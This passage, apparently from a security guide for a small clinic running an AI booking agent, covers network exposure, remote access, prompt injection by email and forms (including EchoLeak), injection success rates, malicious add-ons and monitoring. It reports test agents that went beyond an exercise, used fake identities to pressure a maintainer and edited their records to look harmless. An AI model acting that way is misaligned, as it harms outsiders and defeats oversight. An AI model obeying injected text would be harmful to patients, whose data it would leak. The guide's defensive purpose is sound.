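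A reachable address does not prove that anyone has broken in. Censys found that most of the pages it could open still required a token. SecurityScorecard matched 549 installations with earlier breach activity, but the attackers may not have got in through OpenClaw, and a cloud address may have had a different owner at the time. Some reachable agents may be decoys. Hammouchi and Lenzini's system imitates AI services, including OpenClaw on its usual port, to record what attackers do. Exposure is still a reason to act at once, because a weak token or a new flaw could let an attacker in.

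### Did OpenClaw listen to every network by default?

SecurityScorecard said that OpenClaw listened on 0.0.0.0 by default, and Techzine repeated the claim, but Censys said that it listened only locally. OpenClaw's own records show that the default depended on how someone installed it.

On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw by default listened only for connections from the same machine. Its *Changelog* records that version 2026.1.21 kept the automatic setting on loopback where possible. The outside review found the same default in the code of version 2026.2.6-3, but also found that the project's Docker setup listened beyond loopback. An earlier edition of the OpenClaw documentation confirms the Docker default.

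OpenClaw's current documentation still lists loopback as the default on ordinary computers and 0.0.0.0 when the software detects that it is running in a container. SecurityScorecard's claim was therefore right about Docker but wrong about ordinary installations. According to the review, older versions may have been more permissive, and 78% of the installations in SecurityScorecard's scan still used one of the software's two earlier names.

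Some OpenClaw installations that accepted connections from other computers still required a login. Version 2026.1.29 removed the option to run without one. OpenClaw's *Tailscale* page again lists a mode without a login, for private connections only, and OpenClaw now refuses to start if it would accept connections from other computers with no login configured.

Most of the exposed agents were probably on rented servers. When Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses it had found, 98.6% belonged to hosting and cloud companies. A clinic that follows a guide to running OpenClaw in a container on a cloud server is therefore at much greater risk than one that installs it on an office computer and keeps the default network settings.

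### A check from outside the building

The practice manager can test for the most common kinds of exposure with a phone:

1. On the computer that runs the agent, search the web for "what is my IP address" and write down the result. If the agent is on a rented server, ask the contractor for that server's address.
2. Turn off the phone's Wi-Fi, and any VPN or private-network app, so that it connects like a stranger's phone.
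3. In the phone's browser, type "http://", the address, a colon and 18789. Then try the address without a port number, first with "http://" and then with "https://".
4. If any page appears, even a login page or an error message from a server, take a screenshot and call the contractor. If the browser cannot connect, outsiders probably can't reach the agent at that address and port.

Adding "/healthz" after the port number gives a clearer test of whether an OpenClaw agent is reachable. OpenClaw's *Docker* page describes this as a health check that needs no login, so a reachable agent should reply even if its main page fails to load on a phone.

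The test takes about five minutes. Trying only port 18789 would miss many exposed agents, because only 47% of the pages Hunt.io found in its scan were on that port. Another 30% were on port 80 and 19% on port 443, the ports browsers use when an address has no port number. The three attempts cover the ports used by about 96% of those pages.

The phone test can miss pages that some services publish under a web name unrelated to the clinic's address, so the practice manager should ask the contractor for any such names and try them too. Because the phone test cannot check every port, the contractor should also scan all 65,535 from outside the clinic's network after setting up the agent, and again after any change to the router, firewall or container. The manager can repeat the phone test every month.

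### Choosing a way in

The clinic can do without remote access, or it can let the contractor connect through a private network or tunnel, through a public page with a multi-factor login, or only from permitted IP addresses. The costs below are rough estimates for the clinic.

| Way in | What a stranger can reach | Cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remote access | Nothing | No software, but the contractor has to visit | Very little |
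| Private network or tunnel | Nothing without an approved device, account or key | Free or a small monthly fee, plus an hour or two of setup | Removing lost devices and former staff, installing updates |
| Public page with multi-factor login | The login page | Often included with a hosted agent; extra software or a subscription for a self-hosted one | Replacing lost phones, fixing flaws in the page quickly |
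| Address allow list | Nothing from an address outside the list | Often free, though a fixed internet address may cost extra | Changing the list whenever the contractor's address changes |

Banning remote access is the safest choice and suits an agent that rarely needs attention. But if the agent starts sending wrong replies while the contractor is off site, the front desk can only switch it off and wait. If the contractor mostly works from home, a ban will also tempt them to open a port without telling anyone.

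OpenClaw's *Remote access (SSH, tunnels, and tailnets)* recommends keeping the agent on loopback and reaching it through a private network or an SSH tunnel. SSH lets someone log in to another computer over an encrypted connection. A tunnel sends traffic between the contractor's laptop and the agent through that connection, so the agent's page opens as if it were on the laptop. The SSH login must still be reachable, so it needs a key instead of a guessable password.

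A private network connects approved devices as if they were in the same building. Tailscale, which provides such a network, has two modes with OpenClaw that are easy to confuse. "Serve" makes OpenClaw's control page available only to devices on the private network, while "Funnel" puts it on the public internet. OpenClaw will not start Funnel without a password, but the clinic should still use Serve.

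In Serve mode, OpenClaw by default accepts a person's Tailscale identity in place of its own token. This is convenient, but someone who steals an unlocked laptop may then need no other credential to reach OpenClaw. The contractor can turn off this default and require the token as well. The Tailscale account also needs multi-factor login, because anyone who takes over the account could add their own device. Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

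If the clinic rents its agent, it usually has to accept a public login page with multi-factor authentication. This protects against a stolen password, but strangers can still exploit flaws in the login page. For a self-hosted OpenClaw, the second factor has to come from the private network or from a proxy that checks identity before letting the visitor through, which is more work than the clinic needs.

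An address list is most useful as an extra barrier. Okta's list kept out the thieves who had stolen Drift's tokens, even though the tokens still worked. But many home connections change address from time to time, which may lock the contractor out during an emergency. For the invented clinic, a private network with two approved devices, one for the contractor and one for the practice manager, offers the best balance. The clinic should also have an address list if the supplier or the router makes it easy.

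### Keeping the agent's software up to date

The clinic also needs a routine for updates, because a malicious link or message can still compromise the agent after the control page is closed to outside access. On 29 January 2026, OpenClaw fixed the three serious flaws described in SecurityScorecard's report. When the scan results appeared on 9 February, most of the exposed installations still carried a name the software had used before that release. A delay of less than two weeks is not unusual for a small office, but code for exploiting all three flaws was already public.

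The Australian Signals Directorate advises small businesses to turn on automatic updates for staff computers, tablets and phones, especially for browsers and operating systems. The clinic should do this on all of its devices. Whether to update the agent's own software automatically is harder to decide because an update can change its settings, as OpenClaw's release 2026.9.2 did when it let some agents read other agents' conversations. Waiting a week gives other users time to find faults in a new release, but it also gives attackers another week to exploit faults in the installed version.

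In February 2026, OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater, which is off by default and waits a while before installing a new stable release. It also added the command "openclaw update --dry-run", which shows what an update would do without installing it. If the contractor reliably works every week, manual updates are better because somebody can check the settings afterwards. If weeks often go by without a visit, the clinic should turn on the updater and accept that an update may occasionally break something.

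The weekly routine could take about 20 minutes:

1. Compare the installed version with the latest release and read the security notes.
2. Back up the agent's configuration and data to a place the agent cannot reach.
3. Preview the update, then install it outside opening hours. A serious security fix should go in the same day if possible, and well within the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows.
4. Run the security audit, repeat the checks with the invented patient and try the phone test.
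5. Write down the date and the new version number.

Restarting a container normally runs the old software again, so to update it the contractor has to download the new package, called an image, and recreate the container from it. OpenClaw then converts its databases to the new format and keeps copies of the old ones. If the update fails, the contractor must restore the old data along with the old image, since the old version may not be able to read the converted databases.

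With a hosted agent, the supplier does nearly all of this. The clinic still has to update the computers its staff use to open the administration page, and repeat its own checks when the supplier announces a change.

### How one provider's tool reaches many clients

An MSP usually looks after its clients through a remote-management tool. A small program on each computer connects to the MSP's central server and waits for instructions. A technician can see the screen, install software or run a command, often with full administrator rights and on hundreds of computers at once. Because the program connects outwards, the clinic's router allows the connection without an open port, so the phone test would not detect it.

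An MSP with 60 clients of the clinic's size might manage 1,500 computers from one server. Anyone who takes over that server, or a technician's account on it, can send the same command to every computer. Installing every update and choosing strong passwords would do little to protect the clinic, because its computers are set up to run commands from the MSP's server.

In January 2025, the maker of SimpleHelp, a remote-management product, fixed several serious flaws in it. In May, the security company Sophos reported that attackers had got into a managed service provider's SimpleHelp server, probably through those flaws. The attackers used the server to collect details of computers and users at several of the provider's clients, then to send out DragonForce, a type of ransomware that locks files until the victim pays. They also stole data so that they could threaten to publish it.

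Sophos said that its monitoring service blocked the attack at one client, while clients without the service were hit. Sophos sells that service, so it has an interest in the comparison. But protection that did not depend on the MSP's server had a better chance of working once the attackers controlled that server. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that ransomware groups had also used an unpatched SimpleHelp system to reach customers of a utility billing software provider.

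Despite these cases, the clinic should keep its provider. Without one, its computers might go unpatched for months, which would expose them to a more common kind of attack. The clinic should limit what the provider can do at any one time and keep backups that the remote-management tool cannot delete.

### Controls on outside administrators

Every technician at the managed service provider (MSP) needs a named account with multi-factor login. If technicians share one account, the clinic cannot tell who connected, and a technician who leaves the MSP still knows the password. The clinic should also have its own administrator account, with the password in a sealed envelope in the safe, because an MSP that has the only administrator account can be very hard to remove.

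Organisations should grant outside access only on request where possible. The contractor's account stays disabled until they ask to use it. Someone at the clinic then enables it for a stated job, and it switches off automatically that evening. Attackers sometimes phone offices and pretend to be IT support, so the receptionist should call back on the number in the contract before enabling the account. For one contractor with two sessions a week, this might take five minutes.

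Requiring approval for remote access is harder when a managed service provider (MSP) installs updates at night, when nobody is at the clinic to approve them. The clinic can let scheduled updates run without approval but require it for screen sharing, new software and one-off commands, provided that the MSP's tool can treat these separately. If it can't, the MSP's program on the clinic's computers has permanent administrator access, and the clinic should at least keep the program off any computer that doesn't need it.

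Session logs should show who connected, when, to which computer, and what they did. The clinic needs a copy that the MSP cannot change. Even without understanding the commands, the practice manager can compare the log with the jobs on the invoice once a month and phone the MSP about a 3 a.m. connection that matches none of them.

The contract has to support these arrangements, because an MSP may reasonably refuse extra work that it did not price. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that small businesses ask whoever looks after their websites how quickly they would notice a break-in and report it, and whether they could remove the attacker and restore a recent backup. The same questions suit an MSP. The clinic should also get written answers on these points:

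- which remote-management tool the MSP uses, and how soon it installs security fixes for it
- whether every technician uses multi-factor login, including any subcontractors
- how many hours the MSP has to tell the clinic about a break-in at the MSP itself, even if it has not yet found any harm to the clinic
- who keeps the session logs, for how long, and how the clinic can see them
- what help the MSP will give when the contract ends

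A small client has little power to change a large MSP's standard contract. Several clinics or schools that share a provider could ask for the same terms together. A clinic that gets no useful answers can at least compare its provider with another before it renews.

On the last day of the contract, the clinic or its new provider should remove the old provider's access in an order that does not lock anyone out. The clinic first confirms that its own administrator account works and that it controls its domain name, backups and licences. It then disables the old provider's technician accounts, uninstalls the remote-management program from every computer, removes the old provider's devices from the private network, and revokes any access tokens. It also changes every password the old provider knew, including those for the router and the agent's control page. A week later, someone should check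 the list of connected programs and devices again, because a laptop that was switched off on the last day may still have the remote-management program.

### When the provider uses an agent

An MSP may run its own agent to read support requests, diagnose faults and repair clients' computers. The clinic may never see this agent, and its list of agents won't include it unless somebody asks the MSP whether it uses one.

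The lethal trifecta then extends across many organisations. Anyone at any client can send a support request, and some requests will contain text from outsiders, such as a suspicious email forwarded for advice. If the agent can also reach every client's computers and send messages, an instruction hidden in an email forwarded by a school could make it copy files from the clinic. The agent would be a confused deputy with administrator rights over both. It could also run a mistaken command on all 1,500 computers before anyone looks, whereas a technician may notice the error after the first.

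The main control is to keep clients separate. The agent should have a different account and token for each client, and the software should load only those belonging to the client who sent the request. The agent should start each job with no memory of other clients. OpenClaw advises anyone hosting users who have no reason to trust one another to run a separate copy of its control program for each group, preferably under separate system accounts or on separate computers. A managed service provider (MSP) with 60 clients would then have 60 copies to update, which gives it a financial reason to combine them. A clinic should ask its MSP whether it shares a copy with other clients.

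The agent's permissions should also depend on the task. It can check a disk's free space without approval, but a command that changes a computer should wait until a named technician has seen the exact command and the client's name and approved it. Anything that affects several clients should run on one computer first. Approval is a weaker safeguard when a technician clicks through 200 requests a day, so the MSP needs to require it for few enough changes that the technician can read each request.

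The clinic can add terms to its contract that require the MSP to tell the clinic before giving an agent access to its systems, mark the agent's actions separately from the technicians' in the session log, and accept the same responsibility for the agent's mistakes as for an employee's. The clinic should also be able to refuse the agent and have a person do the work, although the MSP may charge more for that.

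## Handling untrusted messages and add-ons

The clinic can keep strangers out of its agent's control interface, but it still has to let them write to the agent, because a new patient may email from any address. Schools and councils also need to accept messages from unknown senders to do their jobs. A parent may write to a school from a work account, and a council has to accept planning objections from people it doesn't know.

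An add-on is a skill, plug-in, connector or tool server that gives an agent more abilities. Like untrusted messages, add-ons bring in strangers' text and code, but the organisation chooses to install them.

### How hostile text arrives by mail and form

An attacker can put an instruction in an email's body, subject line or attachments, in the sender's display name, or in older messages quoted in the email. Website forms have the same weakness. If the clinic's form has a free-text box for the reason for a visit, whatever someone types there reaches the agent. The form's messages may even look more trustworthy than other email because they come from the clinic's own web server, so a rule that trusts internal mail would let them through.

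Hostile text can also reach the agent long after it was sent. If the booking software copies a patient's comment into the appointment notes, the agent may first read it days later, while looking up something else in the calendar.

Dehghantanha advises operators to treat all emails and uploaded documents as hostile, including mail from known senders, since an attacker may have taken over the account of a hospital that writes to the clinic every week. Being small also offers little protection, because attackers don't need to choose a target. As Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on how it tested the model, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and it will work on every agent vulnerable to it.

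### Why filters and written rules are not enough

Suppliers try to catch these messages with filters. Anthropic uses one to check what an agent's tools bring back, such as the text of an email, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In some products, a second filter blocks dangerous actions by the agent, so an attack has to get past both.

Appointment mail is hard to filter because it consists of requests. "Please send my results to my new doctor at this address" could come from a patient or a thief, and the wording doesn't show which. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate mail. If it wrongly held back 5% of the clinic's 80 daily emails, the front desk would have four extra messages to read a day, which is acceptable. But an attacker can keep rewording a message until the filter misses it.

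Written instructions are even weaker, as Zhang and colleagues showed in their OpenClaw tests. Dehghantanha's survey finds that cleaning up incoming text and marking it as separate from the operator's instructions both help, but not reliably. It recommends that operators assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite. A single crafted email could make Copilot send data to an attacker who had no account in the organisation. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and a feature that removed links.

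The attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The context is the material the assistant is working with, which may include mail and files. Willison (2025) describes the data being sent out in a link's web address when someone clicks the link, but SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the theft needed no action from the user. If so, training staff not to click on links would not have prevented it.

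Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of it in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

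Microsoft knew of a serious flaw for about four months before its customers did. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* attributes the exposure to the default settings, which suggests that a customer with different settings might have been safer. But customers would have had to change them without knowing about the flaw. The useful precautions were general ones, such as correcting old file permissions so that Copilot could find less, or leaving Copilot off for staff who handle mail from the public. Either would have reduced what the flaw exposed, without repairing it.

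### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Gray Swan, a security testing company, developed the most widely reported test together with British and American government institutes and the companies that build models. The test has 37 scenarios in which text planted in the material an agent reads is meant to make it leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. Gray Swan took about 1,800 attacks from public competitions and chose ones that worked against several models.

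The table gives results from September 2026. The Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from Anthropic's card. In the Gray Swan rows, the percentage is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the attempts allowed.

| Model and test | Injection safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | Off | 1 | 0.1% |
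| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | Off | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Off | 15 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | On | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan | Not stated | 15 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | On | 10 | 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, programming, stronger attacker | On | 200 | 36 of 40 scenarios |

These are large improvements. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the Gray Swan scenarios where the agent worked through tools. Where it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. The clinic should therefore prefer an agent that connects to the calendar through a tool.

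The rates also depend heavily on the attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a July figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic's report covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic also leaves out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a criminal who studies the clinic's agent can also tailor attacks to it.

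The last row of the table gives the results for attacks tailored to the target. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 programming scenarios that it then used for the test. With safeguards on, 12.8% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 56.9% without them. Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real life, where the attacker doesn't know the target's setup and repeated attempts risk discovery.

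Without the safeguards, every successful attack in that test was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when another safety filter detects a possible hacking request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A supplier may therefore advertise one model while another handles some of the agent's work. The clinic should ask the supplier which models can answer and which injection filters are on, because a product built on Claude may lack the safeguards of Anthropic's own products.

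Browsing tests can't rule out a low rate of successful prompt injection, although good results have raised hopes that the problem is nearly solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful browser attack on that model in 129 scenarios, but it also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In the browsing test of Fable 5.1, the attacker made 1,100 attempts. If those attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 0.3%.

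### What 200 hostile messages can do

A low success rate per message is less reassuring when an attacker can send as many messages as they like. Suppose each hostile message has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that 200 messages all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of at least one success. Even at 0.1% per message, that chance would be about 18%. The clinic receives about 20,000 appointment emails a year, so 200 hostile ones would be only 1% of them.

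Real attempts are not independent, so repeating an attack helps the attacker much less than the success rate for a single attempt would suggest. In an earlier version of the programming test, with a weaker attacker and safeguards on, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If attempts were independent, 200 tries at that rate would have broken into about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke into 18. The pattern was the same for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100, where independent attempts would have given 99%.

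An average can hide large differences between agents. Suppose one clinic in 100 has an agent that obeys every hostile message, and the other 99 have agents that obey none. The average rate is 1%, and a clinic picked at random has a 1% chance of having an agent that obeys a hostile message, whether it receives one or 200. If every agent instead had an independent 1% chance of obeying each message, the chance of obeying at least one in 200 would be 87%. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, and a clinic has no good way to find out where its own agent falls.

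If the agent writes its own reply to every message, an attacker can also learn from the replies which wording came closest to working. A fixed confirmation gives away much less. Repeated attempts may be noticed, though, since forty strange emails in one morning might make a receptionist suspicious. An email that works on one clinic's agent will probably work on others that use the same product, so a supplier's customers may all be breached in the same week.

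The 87% is a reason to set up the agent so that a malicious message that succeeds can achieve little, rather than to rely on a low success rate per message, though it is not a forecast for the clinic.

### Limiting what a successful message can do

The clinic can't remove untrusted input from the lethal trifecta, so it has to limit the other two parts, which are access to private data and the ability to send data out. The agent's narrow account already reduces the private data it can reach. Most of the remaining work is restricting how the agent can send data out.

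The mail system should allow the agent to send messages of any kind, not just confirmations, only to the address on the patient's file. It should also block copies to anyone else and automatic forwarding. The agent must be unable to edit the addresses on file, because a hidden instruction could otherwise make it change a patient's address, and the next confirmation would go to the attacker. When a patient writes from a new address, a receptionist should deal with it.

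The web addresses the agent can reach need a similar limit. Its software has to contact the calendar, the mail system and the model's supplier, and the contractor or the supplier can block everything else. Any list of permitted sites should be short and specific. A large file-sharing service is a poor choice because an attacker can open an account there too. EchoLeak got around a feature that removed links, so the agent's replies should be plain text with no links or images.

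If the clinic uses the form-based design described earlier, in which the model that reads the email only fills in a short form, the clinic also has to check the form. Ordinary code can confirm that the request type is one of four (book, move, cancel or other) and that the date is a real one within the next two weeks. Any form that fails goes to the front desk. The same check is necessary if a second agent, instead of ordinary code, makes the booking.

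The clinic can go further by replacing the text box on its website form with menus, so that routine requests need no language model. The form shouldn't have a notes field either, because even 200 characters are enough for a hidden instruction. Any comments from patients can go to a receptionist and stay out of the appointment notes that the agent reads.

Replies that the agent writes in its own words should stay as drafts for staff to review. Restricting recipients does not make these replies safe. An attacker could send an email from a forged patient address, with a hidden instruction to tell the patient to ring a certain number about an unpaid bill. The real patient would then receive the attacker's phone number in an email from the clinic's real address. A receptionist who reads the draft beside the original email has a fair chance of noticing, and should check for phone numbers, payment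 requests and details about anyone else.

A council could use the same approach for planning objections. Its agent would read each objection and choose a department from a fixed list, but would be unable to reply. Someone who submits a hostile objection could then do little more than get it sent to the wrong department. They could also try to get other people's objections marked as junk, so the agent should read each objection separately, and a clerk should look through the ones it discards.

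Work that cannot be split, such as answering a parent about a child's support plan, needs more help from staff. A staff member can give the agent access to only that child's plan and send the reply themselves, but if many parents write, this may save too little time to be worthwhile.

### Add-ons as software from strangers

A carelessly chosen add-on removes much of this protection. Dehghantanha gives the example of a malicious calculator plug-in that waits for a certain phrase and then acts with all the agent's privileges. Skills are small add-ons that contain instructions for a particular task, often in plain language and sometimes with program files. Staff may not think of a skill as software because it looks like a page of instructions.

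The largest published scan of skills is in the security company ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers skills from popular public collections. Between March and May 2026, the number of different skills ESET had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000.

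That makes roughly one skill in 300 malicious, but this is not the chance that a clinic will install a bad one, because the scan did not measure how many people used each skill. ESET's malicious group also includes hacking tools, which steal passwords or attack office networks for whoever runs them. A receptionist looking for a calendar skill is unlikely to choose one of these.

ESET's findings about what the skills can do are more useful to the clinic than the total. Among the skills ESET evaluated in more detail, 84% ran commands without the user starting them, 31% downloaded outside tools, 31% used some form of concealment and 6% loaded passwords or keys from the computer. Legitimate skills do some of these things too, and ESET treats the combination of behaviours and the lack of a clear purpose as the warning signs.

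Ordinary antivirus software can miss a harmful skill because the harmful part may be a written instruction rather than code. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, examined a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that none of them flagged. The skill contained almost no code, but its setup instructions, like those of other skills from the same publisher, told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. *Technical Report* (2026) used language models as well as fixed rules to detect threats in real skills, and sorted the threats it found into eight categories.

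Add-ons that promise security need the same suspicion. ESET found "security scanner" skills that only compared files and web addresses with lists of known threats. This check can be useful, but the agent may report "safe" so confidently that nobody looks further.

### How an add-on changes after a check

A clean scan applies only to what was scanned that day, and an add-on can change afterwards, most simply through an update. In an earlier count of just over 60,000 scanned skills, ESET found that 72% were new and the rest were updates of existing ones. An add-on with a legitimate reason and permission to read a key needs only a small edit to send that key to its author.

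A skill's author may be able to change what it makes an agent do without publishing an update. The security firm AIR built a fake skill that contained nothing malicious but sent agents to an outside web page. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, and that AIR then changed the page. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The installed file never changed, so comparing it with the approved copy would not have revealed the change to the page.

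Other add-ons rely on outside program libraries, which can change in the same way, or run on a supplier's server where the clinic can't see them. ESET also found a skill designed to rewrite itself, so it could become harmful without anyone releasing a new version.

### A rule for allowing, pinning and removing add-ons

The clinic's agent needs its mail and calendar connections and probably nothing else. For anything further, the contractor can follow a short rule:

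1. Allow an add-on only if the task requires it, a known supplier publishes it, and the contractor has read all of it. Refuse it if it fetches instructions from the web, asks someone to run a downloaded program, conceals part of its contents or can edit itself.
2. Pin it, which means keeping the exact version that the contractor checked and turning off its automatic updates. Save a copy where the agent can't write, and treat each new version as a new add-on.
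3. Remove it when nobody uses it, when it changes owner or when it asks for more access. Revoke its tokens, delete its files and compare the agent's saved instructions with a clean copy, because changes to them can remain after the add-on has gone.

Reading a one-page skill takes a few minutes, but a tool server may have thousands of lines of code. If the contractor can't review the code, the clinic should use a connection that its agent's supplier maintains under contract, or do without one. The clinic can't pin the version of a connection that runs on the supplier's server, so it has to limit the connection's access and ask for notice of changes.

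Pinning also holds back security fixes, so the contractor should look for new versions of any add-ons during the weekly update routine and read what has changed before installing them. Avoiding this work is a good reason for a clinic with four hours of IT help a week to have no add-ons.

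## Monitoring, stopping and recovering with few staff

Even with a narrow account and no add-ons, the clinic's agent will sometimes do something wrong, probably while the contractor is elsewhere. Front desk staff then have to notice the problem, stop the agent and keep appointments running until help arrives.

### What tends to show first

One of the best-documented cases comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

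On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test computer through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. But the agents had started these actions on 25 July, and the institute had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' filters against hacking, so the case is weak evidence of how often a booking agent would misbehave. It is more useful as evidence about warning signs, because the alarm came from the network rather than the agent. When somebody publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

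At a clinic whose agent moves appointments, data going to an unfamiliar address would be an early sign of theft, and a burst of changes could mean a stolen access token or a mistake the agent keeps repeating. Alerts for these signs would miss a single wrongly moved appointment, which will probably come to light when a patient phones about a confirmation she didn't expect. Every confirmation should therefore say that software made the change and give the clinic's number. Receptionists should treat such a call as a possible incident and stop the agent after two in one day.

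### The UK's advice of August 2026

AISI's case followed others. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. It also reports that a testing error had let one of Meta's models onto the internet, where it exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's NCSC, said the causes differed but nobody had been monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

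The UK Defence Journal reported that on 4 August the NCSC's chief technology officer called for real-time oversight and clear response plans, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace.

Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that the NCSC's advice distinguishes three levels of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action beforehand. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the work. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants oversight by named people, real-time monitoring and technical limits that don't depend on the agent's instructions.

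Turner describes the main audience for the NCSC's advice as organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, while ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) says it also covers small and public bodies. Parts of the advice suit the clinic well. The NCSC suggests running agents only in office hours at first, when people are around to watch, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. It also wants operators to write down "red lines" that the agent must not cross. The clinic could not follow other parts, such as the strictest level of network isolation, which requires a locally hosted model with no outside connection.

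If an agent's text grows too long during a task, its software may compress the text and lose an important restriction, so the NCSC advises repeating critical instructions. The clinic largely avoids this problem by starting a new conversation for every email.

### A log, four alerts and a weekly sample

The agent's log already records each email, tool use, change and blocked action, with a copy that the agent cannot edit. The clinic also needs the mail and calendar systems' own sign-in and change records, because a thief who uses a stolen token goes directly to those systems and leaves nothing in the agent's log.

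Nobody at the clinic will read all this as it arrives, so a few events should send a text message to the front-desk phone. Alerts shouldn't go to the mailbox that the agent reads. The suggested thresholds below are based on 80 emails over an eight-hour day, or about ten an hour.

| Event | Threshold | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to contact an email or web address that the clinic has not approved | Once | The supplier has moved a service to a new address |
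| The agent's account changes an unusual number of bookings | 30 in an hour | A doctor is ill and patients are rebooking |
| Somebody uses the account outside opening hours or from an unknown internet address | Once | The supplier has changed servers |
| The agent's settings or permissions change, or a decoy booking moves | Once | The contractor is running a test |

The decoy is an appointment for the invented patient, which nobody has a reason to move. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC recommended such tripwires in November 2026 as an early warning of attacks by outsiders' agents. They work just as well for spotting a misused account. In the same guidance, the NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make. If the calendar could limit the agent's account to 30 changes an hour, altering all 1,200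 bookings in the two-week window would take 40 hours instead of minutes.

If weekend mail sets off the booking alert every Monday, the contractor should raise the threshold for that morning, because staff soon ignore an alert that is usually false.

Whoever receives an alert should stop the agent first. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security company, told Professional Security that someone must be able to do this "immediately, without a meeting". The person who stopped the agent should then phone the practice manager, who calls the contractor and, if the contractor doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the supplier's emergency number. Only the practice manager can decide to restart the agent.

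Once a week, the practice manager compares 20 randomly chosen emails with what the agent did about them. This takes 90 seconds per email, or half an hour in total. The contractor spends another ten minutes checking that logs are still arriving and reviewing blocked actions.

Checking a random sample of 20 of the week's 400 emails will probably catch a mistake the agent makes often, but will probably miss a single attack. If the agent mishandles 40 of the 400, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one. If it mishandles only four, the chance falls to about 19%. The practice manager should therefore also choose a few cases to check, such as a patient whose appointment moved twice.

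### What approval costs

An approval step makes the agent wait for a person to allow an action. If a receptionist checks all 80 replies each day, at 45 seconds each, this takes an hour a day, or five hours a week, which is more than the contractor works in total. If only eight unusual replies need approval, it takes six minutes a day, or half an hour a week.

The assumed 45 seconds is reasonable for short messages. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites figures for primary care doctors, who spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. Correcting medical text takes much longer. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that speed, 80 drafts would take six hours.

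Approving only the unusual replies leaves 72 a day that nobody reads before they go out. The model shouldn't decide which eight are unusual, because an instruction hidden in an email could make it label that email as routine. Ordinary code can instead flag messages from unknown addresses, messages with attachments and requests that don't fit the form, but it would pass a well-formed request from a forged patient address. It would also miss a mistake by the model, such as booking Thursday when a patient wrote "any day but Thursday".

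### How attention falls with repetition

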